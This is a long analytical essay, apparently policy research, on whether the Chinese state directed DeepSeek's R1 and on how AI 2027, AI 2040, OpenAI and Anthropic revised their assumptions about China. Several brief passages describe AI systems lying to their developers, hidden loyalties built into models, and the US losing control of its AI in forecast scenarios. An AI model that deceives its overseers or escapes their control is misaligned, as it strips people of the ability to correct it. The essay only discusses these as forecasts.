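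These investors have little formal power. Almost all of the second-round money went into a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that a company 99% owned by Liang manages this partnership. DeepSeek vetted would-be investors and gave them little information, and most who asked for better terms were told there was nothing to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. If the state had been directing DeepSeek, state investors would probably not have had to accept Liang's terms.

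Even so, state-owned investors contributed about 29.5 billion yuan (roughly $4.4 billion) over the two rounds, which was 19% of the total and more than Liang put in. At $27,000 a chip, the price implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's server costs, that money would buy about 160,000 chips, more than twice as many as SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek and High-Flyer had in early 2025.

This money may not be a subsidy, since the investors are buying at the same price as Tencent. But DeepSeek no longer funds itself entirely, and its plan to spend state money on chips gives it another reason to listen to officials.

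### The American case against DeepSeek

American officials have argued that DeepSeek was much closer to the Chinese state than its ownership suggested. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made this case in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published on 16 April 2025. Its main accusations were that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, altered its answers to suit the Communist Party, had very probably distilled American models, and used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. The committee also linked Liang's companies to state-connected hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government.

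The evidence for these accusations varies in quality. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, so nobody disputes this. The committee also said the data passed through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that US regulators have kept out of the American market. The security firm Feroot had found code on DeepSeek's web login page that pointed to China Mobile. Outside experts confirmed the finding for the Associated Press, but nobody saw data go to China Mobile during test logins in North America.

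Anyone can confirm the censorship by asking DeepSeek's app about Taiwan. Chinese rules require it of every company that offers a chatbot to the public, however independent the company is otherwise, so it is a condition of permission to operate. The committee based its distillation charge partly on a statement from OpenAI and its claim about chips on outside estimates. Neither claim, even if true, would show that the state directed DeepSeek.

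On 23 June 2025, Reuters reported a stronger accusation from an unnamed senior State Department official, who said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this support went beyond access to its open models, and that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. The official also accused the company of passing user information to the Chinese authorities and of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

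The official published no documents, and Reuters could not verify the procurement figure. A mention in a procurement record might mean that DeepSeek had a contract with the military, or that a supplier had downloaded R1 and built it into a product, which would not require DeepSeek's help. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia said its own review found that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. China's foreign ministry had responded to earlier complaints about DeepSeek by saying that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would.

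If the official was right about everything, DeepSeek would be a willing military supplier, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use its app or sell it chips. But that would not mean the military set DeepSeek's research goals. In the same summer, the US defence department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and these companies remained in charge of their own research.

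The better argument for state control rests on Beijing's power over companies rather than on any of these allegations. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and a company has no independent court in which to resist an order. On this view, DeepSeek's ownership hardly matters because Beijing can take over whenever it likes. The case of Manus supports this, since moving to Singapore did not put the company out of reach. But this argument concerns what the state could do, while R1 is evidence about what it had done by January 2025. A government that can command a laboratory at any time may choose not to until the technology seems important enough.

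In October 2026, China Mobile bought about 7.7% of DeepSeek's second funding round, which comes to 1.3% of the company. The investment does not confirm the committee's report, because buying shares then does not show that China Mobile was receiving users' data in early 2025.

### What national policy asks for

If the state set the leading developers' goals, their work should resemble its plans. Chinese AI policy is mainly about putting AI to use. According to ChinaTalk, on 28 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. One target is over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. ChinaTalk notes that the plan barely discusses competition between countries, though it treats open-source models as strategic assets.

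China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026 and running to 2030, gives AI much more prominence than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls AI the organising logic of the whole industrial programme. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence only as something to "explore".

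Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, points out that the new plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods, partners and spending on state-funded projects. He says the plan does this because state universities make many of China's discoveries and companies struggle to turn them into products. He also warns that the plan gives few specifics.

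DeepSeek's stated aims fit these plans poorly. Liang told investors that DeepSeek cared only about the intelligence of its models, whereas the state wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices. If officials were choosing DeepSeek's goals, the company would probably offer more products for those places. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and business software, seems to fit the AI+ plan much better.

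State support for the industry is nonetheless extensive. *Full Stack* (2025), a RAND study by Kyle Chan and colleagues, documents it at every layer of AI, from chips and data centres to research laboratories and applications. It includes investment funds, subsidised compute and help with recruiting and training researchers. Chan and colleagues expect this support to speed up Chinese progress, while private companies do much of the leading work on models. Most of the support they describe falls at the levels of subsidy and favoured access.

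The same pattern appears in the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. The fund put 1 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds, a total of about a thirtieth of its capital. The government could have put in far more if it had wanted to concentrate its resources on the country's best-known laboratory.

Those who expect more central control can cite Xi's April 2025 speech to a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, in which he said China should use its "new whole-nation system" to develop AI. The phrase recalls how China built its nuclear weapons and satellites, with the state assigning people and factories to one goal. It can now also cover looser arrangements in which companies, universities and ministries share the work. The speech shows that a national project would fit the leadership's thinking,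 but not that anyone had started one.

### Whether China has pooled its chips

A national project to build a frontier model would need a very large number of chips in one place. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that the Five-Year Plan calls for a national computing network to share compute across the country. The network would send jobs to data centres with spare capacity. The word "pool" in Chinese plans refers to this sharing, though it is easily misread as gathering chips in one place.

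Connecting half-empty data centres in several provinces is useful for running finished models and for small training jobs, but much less useful for training a frontier model, because it does not produce one large cluster.

The government's immediate problem was that China's chips were too scattered. Schaefer describes local officials who built data centres to meet targets, often without enough electricity or customers, while state companies and agencies ran small facilities. China's rate of cloud use was about 28%, and the US rate was about 60%. The new plan is meant to stop the waste by giving Beijing more say over where data centres go. Triolo notes that it also proposes to look into "ultra-large" computing clusters. These could one day house a national project, but commercial cloud companies build large clusters too.

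The best evidence that China had not pooled its chips is how its AI companies behaved in late 2026. According to Zhidongxi's summary, DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round partway through, partly because prices for Nvidia's best chips kept rising. A laboratory that got its chips from the state would not have had to worry about their price. Moonshot feared losing the data centres it rented abroad, and Z.ai was delaying a model partly for lack of compute. Alibaba and ByteDance kept developing competing models on their own hardware. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, the state brings the country's AI companies together in a Centralized Development Zone.

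DeepSeek's investors could be the start of a more centralised effort. Besides the state telecoms companies, they include the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker CXMT, and Tencent. Together with Huawei, they could supply most of what a national laboratory would need. According to 杨, though, DeepSeek itself sought investors that could help its business, and a private company that is short of chips has good reason to want chipmakers as shareholders. The case for centralisation would be stronger if these companies began reserving chips for DeepSeek at the expense of paying customers, but there is no public evidence of that.

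As of early December 2026, China had very likely not centralised its frontier AI work. A project that used most of the country's advanced chips would have to take them from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and those companies' customers would notice. A smaller secret programme could exist without outsiders knowing, since the military might have a few thousand chips of its own.

### What private ownership and official support can prove

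R1 showed that a Chinese company could roughly match o1 without the state in charge, but not that the state was staying out of the AI race. No known state programme paid for R1 or set its goals, and some people concluded from this that there was no state race. They were treating DeepSeek as typical, although Z.ai depended much more on public money. They also wrongly assumed that a state can race only by directing the laboratories. A government can leave research to companies while it builds power stations, finances chip factories and keeps foreign buyers away from its start-ups. Even the Manhattan Project-style programme that the USCC recommended to Congress would have worked mainly through contracts with private companies.

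The state's embrace of DeepSeek is weak evidence for the opposite view, that R1 was a state project, because Xi would have wanted to be seen with Liang whether the success was private or the state's own. To support that view, state help would have to come before the model and affect how DeepSeek made it. The known meetings, the pressure over Huawei chips and the state investments all came on or after the day of the release. Records of government grants, chips or research assignments from 2023 or 2024 would make a real case, but neither the House committee nor the State Department official produced any.

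The second argument may work better for later models. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Huawei chips in 2027, as Chinese media expect, it will have state-owned shareholders and will have had two years of official encouragement to buy Chinese. Even then, it will be hard to tell how much Beijing influenced the choice, because US rules bar DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's best chips and it might turn to Huawei without any orders from the state. Observers could distinguish state influence from a lack of alternatives only if DeepSeek could legally get better American chips in sufficient numbers and used Huawei's anyway.

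## How the authors of AI 2027 treated China after R1

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published on 3 April 2025, ten weeks after R1, the Chinese state takes charge of frontier AI (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become superintelligent within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, and Scott Alexander is a blogger. They had seen R1 before they published, so the scenario is evidence of how forecasters responded to the release, but not of what they had assumed before it.

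### DeepCent and the Centralized Development Zone

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out any real one: OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese one. A note lists DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the real Chinese companies with strong AI projects.

In AI 2027, DeepCent gets little help from its government until mid-2026. Export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents added, Huawei made 800,000, smugglers brought in 450,000, and 250,000 were legal imports. DeepCent does impressive work with its small share and trails OpenBrain by about six months.

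In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the General Secretary of the Communist Party, who has always preferred factories to software companies, decides to nationalise AI research. At first the companies only exchange ideas. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing work among their data centres, and the best researchers are joining a collective led by DeepCent. A Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives over 80% of China's new AI chips. The collective uses almost half of the country's AI compute. The rest runs workloads such as recommendation algorithms or sits in small, scattered clusters.

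Pooling chips doesn't close the gap, because OpenBrain's better models speed up its research. So in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2. DeepCent still has only half of OpenBrain's compute, on worse and more varied chips, but the stolen model lets it keep up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander describes the outcome as near-parity.

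The plot depends on this short lag. Later in 2027, researchers at OpenBrain discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the company has to decide whether to slow down. According to a summary by the AI Futures Project, one reason to press on is that China is only a few months behind. With a lead of two years, OpenBrain could have stopped to investigate.

AI 2027 mentions R1 in two notes. One compares DeepCent's six-month lag with the single month between the releases of o1 and R1. The authors think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI probably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before it launched o1. Their estimate roughly agrees with the one to four months measured on Epoch AI's index. In the other note, OpenBrain generates training text and keeps only the good examples, a method the authors credit to DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

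AI 2027 drops the two-year Chinese lag that Schmidt had claimed in May 2024. State direction begins during the story, on a date that readers can check, instead of being assumed from the start. Secrecy comes with it, since the CDZ isolates its researchers and cuts its outside connections. The scenario strengthens the assumption that Chinese labs imitate, as DeepCent can't keep pace in 2027 without stealing a model. It is unclear how much of this came from R1. AI 2027 went through many rewrites, and only a draft from before January 2025 would show how it treated China before the release.

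### The arithmetic of the American lead

Many readers complained that the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project replied in a blog post, *Why America Wins*. The post is undated but treats work from April 2025 as recent, so it probably came out within weeks of the scenario. The team stands by its forecast that China will lag the US by three to six months through 2028, and attributes the lag almost entirely to compute.

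The team estimated that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected little change through 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters, gives the same 75% and 15% for the share of total performance in its dataset. (Such a dataset would miss any clusters that China kept hidden.)

By these figures, the US has five times as much compute as China. But no company owns a whole country's chips. The team put Google at about 15% of the world total, OpenAI at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek at barely 1%. In its forecast, China gathers two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, into one national project. American chips stay scattered among competitors, though the leading company's share grows to between 15 and 20%. The American lead that matters is then

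15% ÷ 10% = 1.5 times, or at most 20% ÷ 10% = 2 times

The estimate of China's share may be a little high. According to the same post, Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. They would then get 1/6.4 as much new compute (1/(4 × 1.6)). If this continued, and the US share stayed at 75%, China's would gradually fall to about 12%, the figure in *AI 2027*. Two-thirds of 12% is 8%, and the leading American company would have 1.9 to 2.5 times that.

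### If China does not pool its chips

The formula used earlier for export controls gives a rough idea of how much centralization matters. It assumes that compute grows equally fast on both sides and that both learn of new methods at the same time.

| Largest Chinese developer's share of world compute | US leader's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (two-thirds of China's chips) | 1.5–2 times | 2–3 months |
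| 5% (one-third) | 3–4 times | 5–6 months |
| 1% (DeepSeek's share in 2025, by the team's estimate) | 15–20 times | 12–14 months |

If the strongest Chinese developer remained as small as DeepSeek was, it would lag by about a year, well beyond the forecast of three to six months. The forecast therefore depends on some concentration of chips, but not necessarily on a national project. A private company with a third of China's chips would trail by five or six months, and it could acquire that share by outspending its rivals or buying them.

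The forecast also depends on the US not doing the same. In the scenario's figures for early 2027, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute, and the other American companies together have five times DeepCent's. A project that merged all the American companies would have seven times DeepCent's compute, and the formula would give a lag of about nine months. The team acknowledges that its assumptions favour China here.

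R1 fits poorly with an argument that relies so heavily on compute. If OpenAI had five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, the formula predicts that R1 should have trailed o1 by seven to ten months, but it trailed by one to four. This is probably because training a reasoning model took little extra compute in early 2025, so a small share of the world's chips was enough. The team's own post offers a second explanation, that secrets leak as companies learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's researchers. The team thinks this is why all the large developers are within about a year of one another.

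Leaks and distillation both shorten the lag without requiring China to pool its chips, which may be why DeepCent is only six months behind in the scenario before the CDZ exists. The purpose of centralization in the story is to stop the lag from growing once American AI starts to speed up American research.

### The $1.6 billion claim and the value of talent

The AI Futures Project rejects R1's reported low cost. Early reports gave a training budget of $6 million, but according to *Why America Wins*, later analysis suggested that the real cost was "probably closer to $1.6 billion." That figure matches SemiAnalysis's estimate for all of DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's servers, so it doesn't correct the reported training cost. The final training of V3 and R1 came to about $5.9 million in notional rent.

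To show that DeepSeek had succeeded with a large number of chips, the AI 2027 team could simply have cited SemiAnalysis's count of about 60,000. Its claim that DeepSeek had bought them "just before the chip sanctions kicked in" is partly right. High-Flyer had its A100s before the first controls, and companies in China could legally buy H800s until October 2023. But the fund had been buying chips for years for its own reasons. CSIS quotes two 2023 interviews with Liang Wenfeng. In one, he recalled having 100 chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and in the other he spoke of wanting to find a model that could describe the whole financial market.

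None of this affects the calculation of the American lead, which is based on each developer's share of the world's chips, not on training costs. The error matters more for the team's judgement of DeepSeek's methods. V3 cost slightly less than the long-term trend would have predicted, but a reader who believes that R1 cost $1.6 billion will conclude that its efficiency was an illusion. The team also made a better argument, that R1 probably did not offer the best performance for its price compared with Western models from around the same time.

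Other readers had objected that China could make up for having fewer chips with more researchers, since it produces twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the US. The team assumes for the sake of argument that China ends up with two to four times as much talent, but replies that the extra researchers would mostly be waiting to use the same chips. In its model, 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best people working today, would speed up progress only 25-fold, so it argues that two to four times as much talent "barely even registers".

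That last step is too quick, because the first few doublings of a workforce usually help more than later ones. Even if every doubling helped equally, 25-fold progress from 1,000 times the talent would imply

speed-up = talent^(log 25 ÷ log 1,000) = talent^0.47

so two to four times the talent would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. (This may be too high, because the researchers in the team's model are also better than average.) An advantage of that size would be worth having. It would not make up for a fivefold shortage of compute, though, and the US could learn many of the resulting methods from Chinese papers.

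### Slower AI and slower chip machines

The AI Futures Project's confidence in America depended on AI starting to improve itself rapidly before the 2030s. If that took longer, it agreed that China would be in a strong position, because by then China might be making many more of its own chips. Much of what the team wrote over the next year was about whether rapid self-improvement would start that soon.

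Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also wrote a personal forecast, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, over three Sundays. The story starts in January 2026, and AI does not match the best human programmers until 2032. In the second half of 2026, Chinese leaders wake up to AI, as they do in *AI 2027*, but this time they are unsure what to do about it and put their money into the chip industry. Government spending on the industry rises from $40 billion to $120 billion a year. The "national champions" are chip companies such as Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, rather than AI developers.

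Dean's story has two endings. If AI improves itself very quickly after 2032, the US is still ahead but loses control of its AI. If progress is slower, China takes the lead by producing more robots and eventually more compute. Dean assumes that Chinese AI is centralized by then, as in the original scenario but six years later. The Chinese victory doesn't depend on R1, because it follows from giving China more time to build.

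In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first chapters with what had happened. The quantities the team had forecast, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The paper covered only 2025, so it did not grade the China chapters, which begin in mid-2026.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the roughly 15 months from April 2025 to China's awakening in mid-2026 would become about 23 months (15 ÷ 0.65), so the awakening would come around March 2027. The theft of Agent-2 would move from February 2027 to about February 2028. This is only a rough guide, because Chinese politics need not slow down in step with benchmark scores. But in the scenario, AI progress alarms the Chinese leadership, so slower progress gives it less reason to act.

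The grading also found that the top American companies were at most two months apart, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind. A company with an American competitor two months behind would find it hard to slow down even if China were years behind.

Dean also worked on a forecast of China's ability to make its own chipmaking machines. Photolithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon. Immersion DUV machines can make 7-nanometre chips, and the newer EUV machines can make finer ones. China already makes 7-nanometre chips, but on machines from the Dutch company ASML. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, before tighter controls stopped sales of many advanced models.

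AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, bases its estimates on ASML's history. One method matches China's best machine with an old ASML model and adds the time ASML needed from there. China's 2025 DUV prototype resembles ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7 nanometres eight years after that, and factories used such machines for large-scale production 11 years after, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China. The other method counts from when each industry began work on the technology.

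| Machine in large-scale use | From the current prototype | From the start of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nanometres | 2033–2036 | 2032–2038 |
| EUV, 5 nanometres | 2037–2039 | 2038–2044 |

In Dean's story, Chinese DUV machines were mass-producing such chips by late 2027, though talking to experts had already led Dean to think this was too early. The new estimate is about eight years later. It rests on a single company's experience, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, and some used to work for ASML. AI could also speed up the research. But Chinese chipmakers avoid domestic machines whenever they can get better ones, and China's suppliers of lenses, lasers and chemicals are far less experienced than ASML's.

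If the forecast is right, China would still be short of chips during an AI takeoff around 2030. That would make Dean's slow ending, in which China outproduces the US in the 2030s, harder to believe. The stated reasons for all these revisions are benchmark scores, revenues and the history of ASML, not R1.

### A treaty with a country that is losing

The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends steps the US and China should take to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a proposal the team calls Plan A. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the team puts the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15%, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25 to 50%.

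In Plan A, the American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. Chinese leaders fear unemployment, unrest, AI that nobody controls, and what the US would do to them if it reached superintelligence first. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who was not a co-author this time, adds that China is losing the race and so would benefit from an enforced tie. If China caught up, it would therefore have one less reason to sign the treaty.

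| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast | Recommendation |
| AI research fully automated if nobody intervenes | 2027 | 2030 |
| Chinese lag | About six months in mid-2026, then a few months | China is losing the race before the treaty |
| Chinese share of world AI compute | 12% in mid-2026 | 11% in 2026, about 16% by the end of the decade |
| Openness | Closed national project from 2026 | Almost all AI research public from 2030, under the treaty |
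| Role of the Chinese state | Merges the leading developers | Negotiates and enforces the treaty while companies train the models |

The compute shares on the right come from another scenario project, Europe 2031. An early draft of its *Compute Forecast* attributes them to the AI Futures Project, along with an American share that falls from 87% to 84%. The published version uses a Chinese share of about 15% by 2031 and credits forthcoming work by the same team. By these figures, the US has eight times China's total compute in 2026 and about five times at the end of the decade, so the team still expects the ratio it used in *Why America Wins*.

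In Plan A, DeepSeek and Alibaba go on training models as separate companies, in data centres that foreign inspectors can visit. The treaty removes the reason for a Chinese national project, so this doesn't mean the team has abandoned its forecast of one. Plan A also recommends that both countries adopt total research transparency, to make it harder for anyone to build hidden loyalties into a model. That is a recommendation, not a prediction that Chinese companies will stay as open as they were in 2025.

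The plan also assumes that the Chinese government will cheat if it can. Alexander writes that China might hide about 1.5% of its chips from inspectors and train a military AI on them, but that this would take more than ten years to become decisive. In Plan B, which the authors advise against, the US is the side that centralizes. It merges its leading laboratories into one project under the president and sabotages China's.

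The authors refer readers to one of the endings of *AI 2027* for Plan C, in which the leading American company uses part of its lead to work on safety. They evidently still consider the older story a fair account of what could happen without a treaty.

Kokotajlo seems to have changed his position on imitation. In a summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that he now wants the US to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Their summary gives the reason that Chinese progress "largely piggybacks on US progress", so slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too. A year earlier, the team had described leaks in every direction, with America and China each taking the other's ideas. The AI Futures Project followed up in August 2026 with tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

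If Kokotajlo is right, OpenBrain's dilemma in *AI 2027* is less severe than it looked. A Chinese company six months behind would catch up during a six-month American pause, but would then have no one to follow. The record so far fits this view, since no major new capability has appeared first in a Chinese model. But relying on it is risky, because a shortage of chips may have kept Chinese developers from going first, and an American pause would give them time to get more chips.

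### The awakening of 2026

By December 2026 most of the period covered by "China Wakes Up" had passed.

| In the scenario | In reality, as far as is known |
|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | About 11% |
| China has 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 and 3 million in mid-2026 | About 2 million at the end of 2025 |
| The best Chinese developer is six months behind | Four to eight months, depending on the measure |
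| The leadership commits itself to a race for AGI | National plans concentrate on putting AI to use |
| Companies pool ideas, then weights and data centres | Companies compete and publish their models |
| Over 80% of new AI chips go to the CDZ | No public sign of such a zone |

The first three rows are impressive for a forecast from April 2025. The 11% comes from Epoch AI's data on chip owners, as cited by Europe 2031. The chip count is derived from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total of about 2 million. Steady growth from 1.5 million to 3 million would have reached 2.1 million by then. But the amount smuggled could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put the total between about 1.5 and 2.8 million.

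*AI 2027* was much less successful in portraying the Chinese leadership. Chan (2026), who co-wrote RAND's *Full Stack*, told a US House committee in April that Beijing's goal was not AGI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as strengthening its position as the assembly hub for robots, autonomous vehicles and other machines that run on AI.

Chinese officials became alarmed in mid-2026, when AI 2027 said they would. But the measures they proposed after Claude Mythos concerned exports and foreign access, and would not have moved the companies or their chips.

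Defenders of the scenario can reply that China's awakening is only late. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would come in early 2027, about when Alexander's April 2025 summary had already placed it. But the 65% figure is based only on 2025, and American models improved much faster in the second half of 2026. If rapid American progress prompts the Chinese leadership to act, the leadership has had more reason for alarm since the summer than that figure suggests. Even the original schedule does not include the theft of Agent-2 until February 2027. The accusations against Chinese companies so far concern distillation, not stolen weights.

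The recent acceleration will also test whether China can stay close without pooling its chips. Suppose American progress doubles in speed, as AI 2027 expects when AI does most of the programming, while China starts six months behind and continues at the old rate. The lag stays the same for the first six months, because Chinese models are still repeating progress that the Americans made at the old speed. It then grows by half a month every month, reaching nine months a year after the acceleration began.

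If the acceleration began in the summer of 2026, the lag should start to grow early in 2027. A lag of nine months or more by that summer, with Chinese companies still working separately, would fit the claim in AI 2027 that China needs centralization to keep up. But the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips could also produce a lag that long. A lag that stayed near six months despite the rule would be stronger evidence against the claim than a longer lag would be for it.

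## How other forecasters, companies and think tanks revised their assumptions

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* after R1 came out. Many others had taken a position on Chinese AI before January 2025 and then had to decide whether to revise it.

Some organizations changed their assumptions after R1. OpenAI partly did so, publishing scenarios in which China comes out ahead. Anthropic kept its assumption that export controls hold China back, but offered an explanation for why Chinese models were close anyway. Others now expected the controls to have their effect later. The best example is Heim and Huang's argument, made the week after R1's release, that the controls would be tested once a frontier model needed 100,000 chips.

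Others said nothing, which is hard to document because they may have spoken elsewhere, but it is easier to show that a particular text leaves out a point. In the documents discussed below, OpenAI and Anthropic both describe Chinese AI as a state effort, and neither mentions that a hedge fund paid for R1.

### OpenAI's four futures

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in an early 2025 interview with Brunswick Review (*A Race for the World*) that the US was ahead but that a "Sputnik moment" for AI might be coming.

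OpenAI showed most clearly that it had revised its view of Chinese competitors when it released the weights of its GPT-oss models in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models, according to R&D World. But OpenAI kept GPT-5, its best model that month, closed.

Around the turn of 2026, OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team published *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, which describes four scenarios for the next two years. According to DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, the two axes of the original chart are American compute relative to China's and the spread of American AI.

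| | US pulls ahead in compute | US compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| American AI spreads most | America's AI Century | The US Standard |
| Chinese AI spreads most | China's AI+ World | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics |

China does best in the scenarios in the bottom row. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", it leads in models, chips and adoption after export controls ease, China makes technical breakthroughs and the US slows down. In "China's AI+ World", the US keeps adding compute, but China wins customers with lower prices and models adapted to their needs.

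The axes do not include how far China lags. A forecaster who thought in 2024 that a two-year lead would settle the contest had no need to ask who would use the models, but in "China's AI+ World" China can gain ground without catching up at the frontier. The popularity of R1's free weights did much to suggest this change of assumption.

The team was less willing to reconsider the role of the state. It contrasts an American free market with China's "state-industrial approach" in all four scenarios. In a second post, *DeepSeek at 1*, it wrote that Z.ai's sale of shares in Hong Kong showed Beijing was willing to turn model builders into national infrastructure. Z.ai has state investors, but it may have sold the shares simply because it needed money.

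That post also contains OpenAI's warning of another "seismic shock". The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* dates the warning to the week before R1's first anniversary, but its headline makes the warning sound more definite than it was. In the English text that NetEase reprinted, the team says only that its assessment could change, perhaps through another shock like R1, which might come in hardware. The team gives no date or probability and doesn't say what would count as a shock, so nobody can judge whether the warning was right.

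The team described the previous year more exactly, calling China's progress in 2025 "uneven" and blaming a lack of compute. Epoch AI's index supports the description of progress as uneven, since the best Chinese score hardly moved from July to December. The explanation about compute is in tension with Altman's remark to reporters in August that his instinct was that export controls don't work. Controls can slow a country down without achieving their purpose, but OpenAI didn't explain how the two views fit together.

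OpenAI has a commercial interest in these scenarios. The best one for the US depends on the country overcoming power shortages and permitting delays, which are also obstacles to OpenAI's own data centres. The previous September, OpenAI (2025) had published a blueprint for American infrastructure that presented its Stargate building programme as part of a national effort. A company that wants permits has little reason to look for a scenario in which more data centres make no difference, though this doesn't make the analysis wrong.

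One copy of the scenarios includes a commentary written from a Chinese perspective. Its author objects that the scenarios take American leadership as the goal, and thinks China can do without the best model if it uses AI in factories, logistics and cheap devices. The author gives "China's AI+ World" a 40% chance but doesn't explain where the number comes from. The objection fits official Chinese plans fairly well.

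### Anthropic's explanation for a short lag

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two scenarios. In the first, the US tightens its export controls and stops distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, the US does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic accepts that China's lag in 2026 was short, estimating that the US led by "at least several months", but it still calls US export controls "incredibly successful". It attributes the short lag to Chinese laboratories' talented staff and to their getting around the chip shortage, both by smuggling chips or renting them abroad and by training on the outputs of American models. If the US closes both routes, Anthropic expects the shortage to hold Chinese laboratories back. It cites estimates that Huawei would make 4% as much computing power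 as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and that with tighter controls the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The formula used earlier for export controls shows what this would take. If compute grows equally fast in both countries, an 11-fold gap gives

lag = log 11 ÷ log 13.8 = 0.91 years, or 11 months

This is just short of Anthropic's range. Suppose instead that the controls hold Chinese growth to a doubling each year while American compute grows 4.6 times. After a year the gap is 11 × 2.3 = 25-fold, and China's yearly improvement, from compute and methods together, is a factor of 2 × 3 = 6:

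lag = log 25 ÷ log 6 = 1.8 years, or about 22 months

A lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore possible, but most of it depends on slowing the growth of Chinese compute every year. The formula also predicted a longer lag for R1 than actually occurred, so these figures may be too high.

Anthropic's added cause fits Kimi K3, if the White House is right that Moonshot used banned chips, but it fits the original R1 badly. DeepSeek reports training R1 on chips it could buy legally, and nobody has shown that the model needed OpenAI's outputs. Anthropic's paper cites a later version of R1 for its weak safeguards and reports that DeepSeek used banned chips for a newer model, but it doesn't discuss how DeepSeek made the original R1.

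This kind of explanation can also become impossible to refute, because its defenders can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame evasion if they keep up. Anthropic partly avoids this by giving a number and a year. The US restricted rented chips abroad in November 2026, and American companies have become better at blocking distillation. If both barriers hold and Chinese models still trail by only six months in 2028, Anthropic's account would be hard to defend. Anthropic could make this test clearer by stating now how much smuggling can occur before a barrier no longer counts as having held.

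Anthropic's paper *2028* also said that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models private. That was a fair description of Alibaba, but not of Moonshot or Z.ai, which kept publishing the weights of their best models.

Anthropic would gain from all three policies it recommends. Export controls limit its Chinese competitors' compute, and action against distillation protects its product. Jones (2026), a policy analyst at Failure-First AI Research, considers the third, promoting American AI abroad, the most clearly self-interested. Jones also points out that the law on distillation is unsettled and that Anthropic is trying to define the category. But Anthropic gives up income by not selling Claude in China, which suggests that it believes at least some of what it says.

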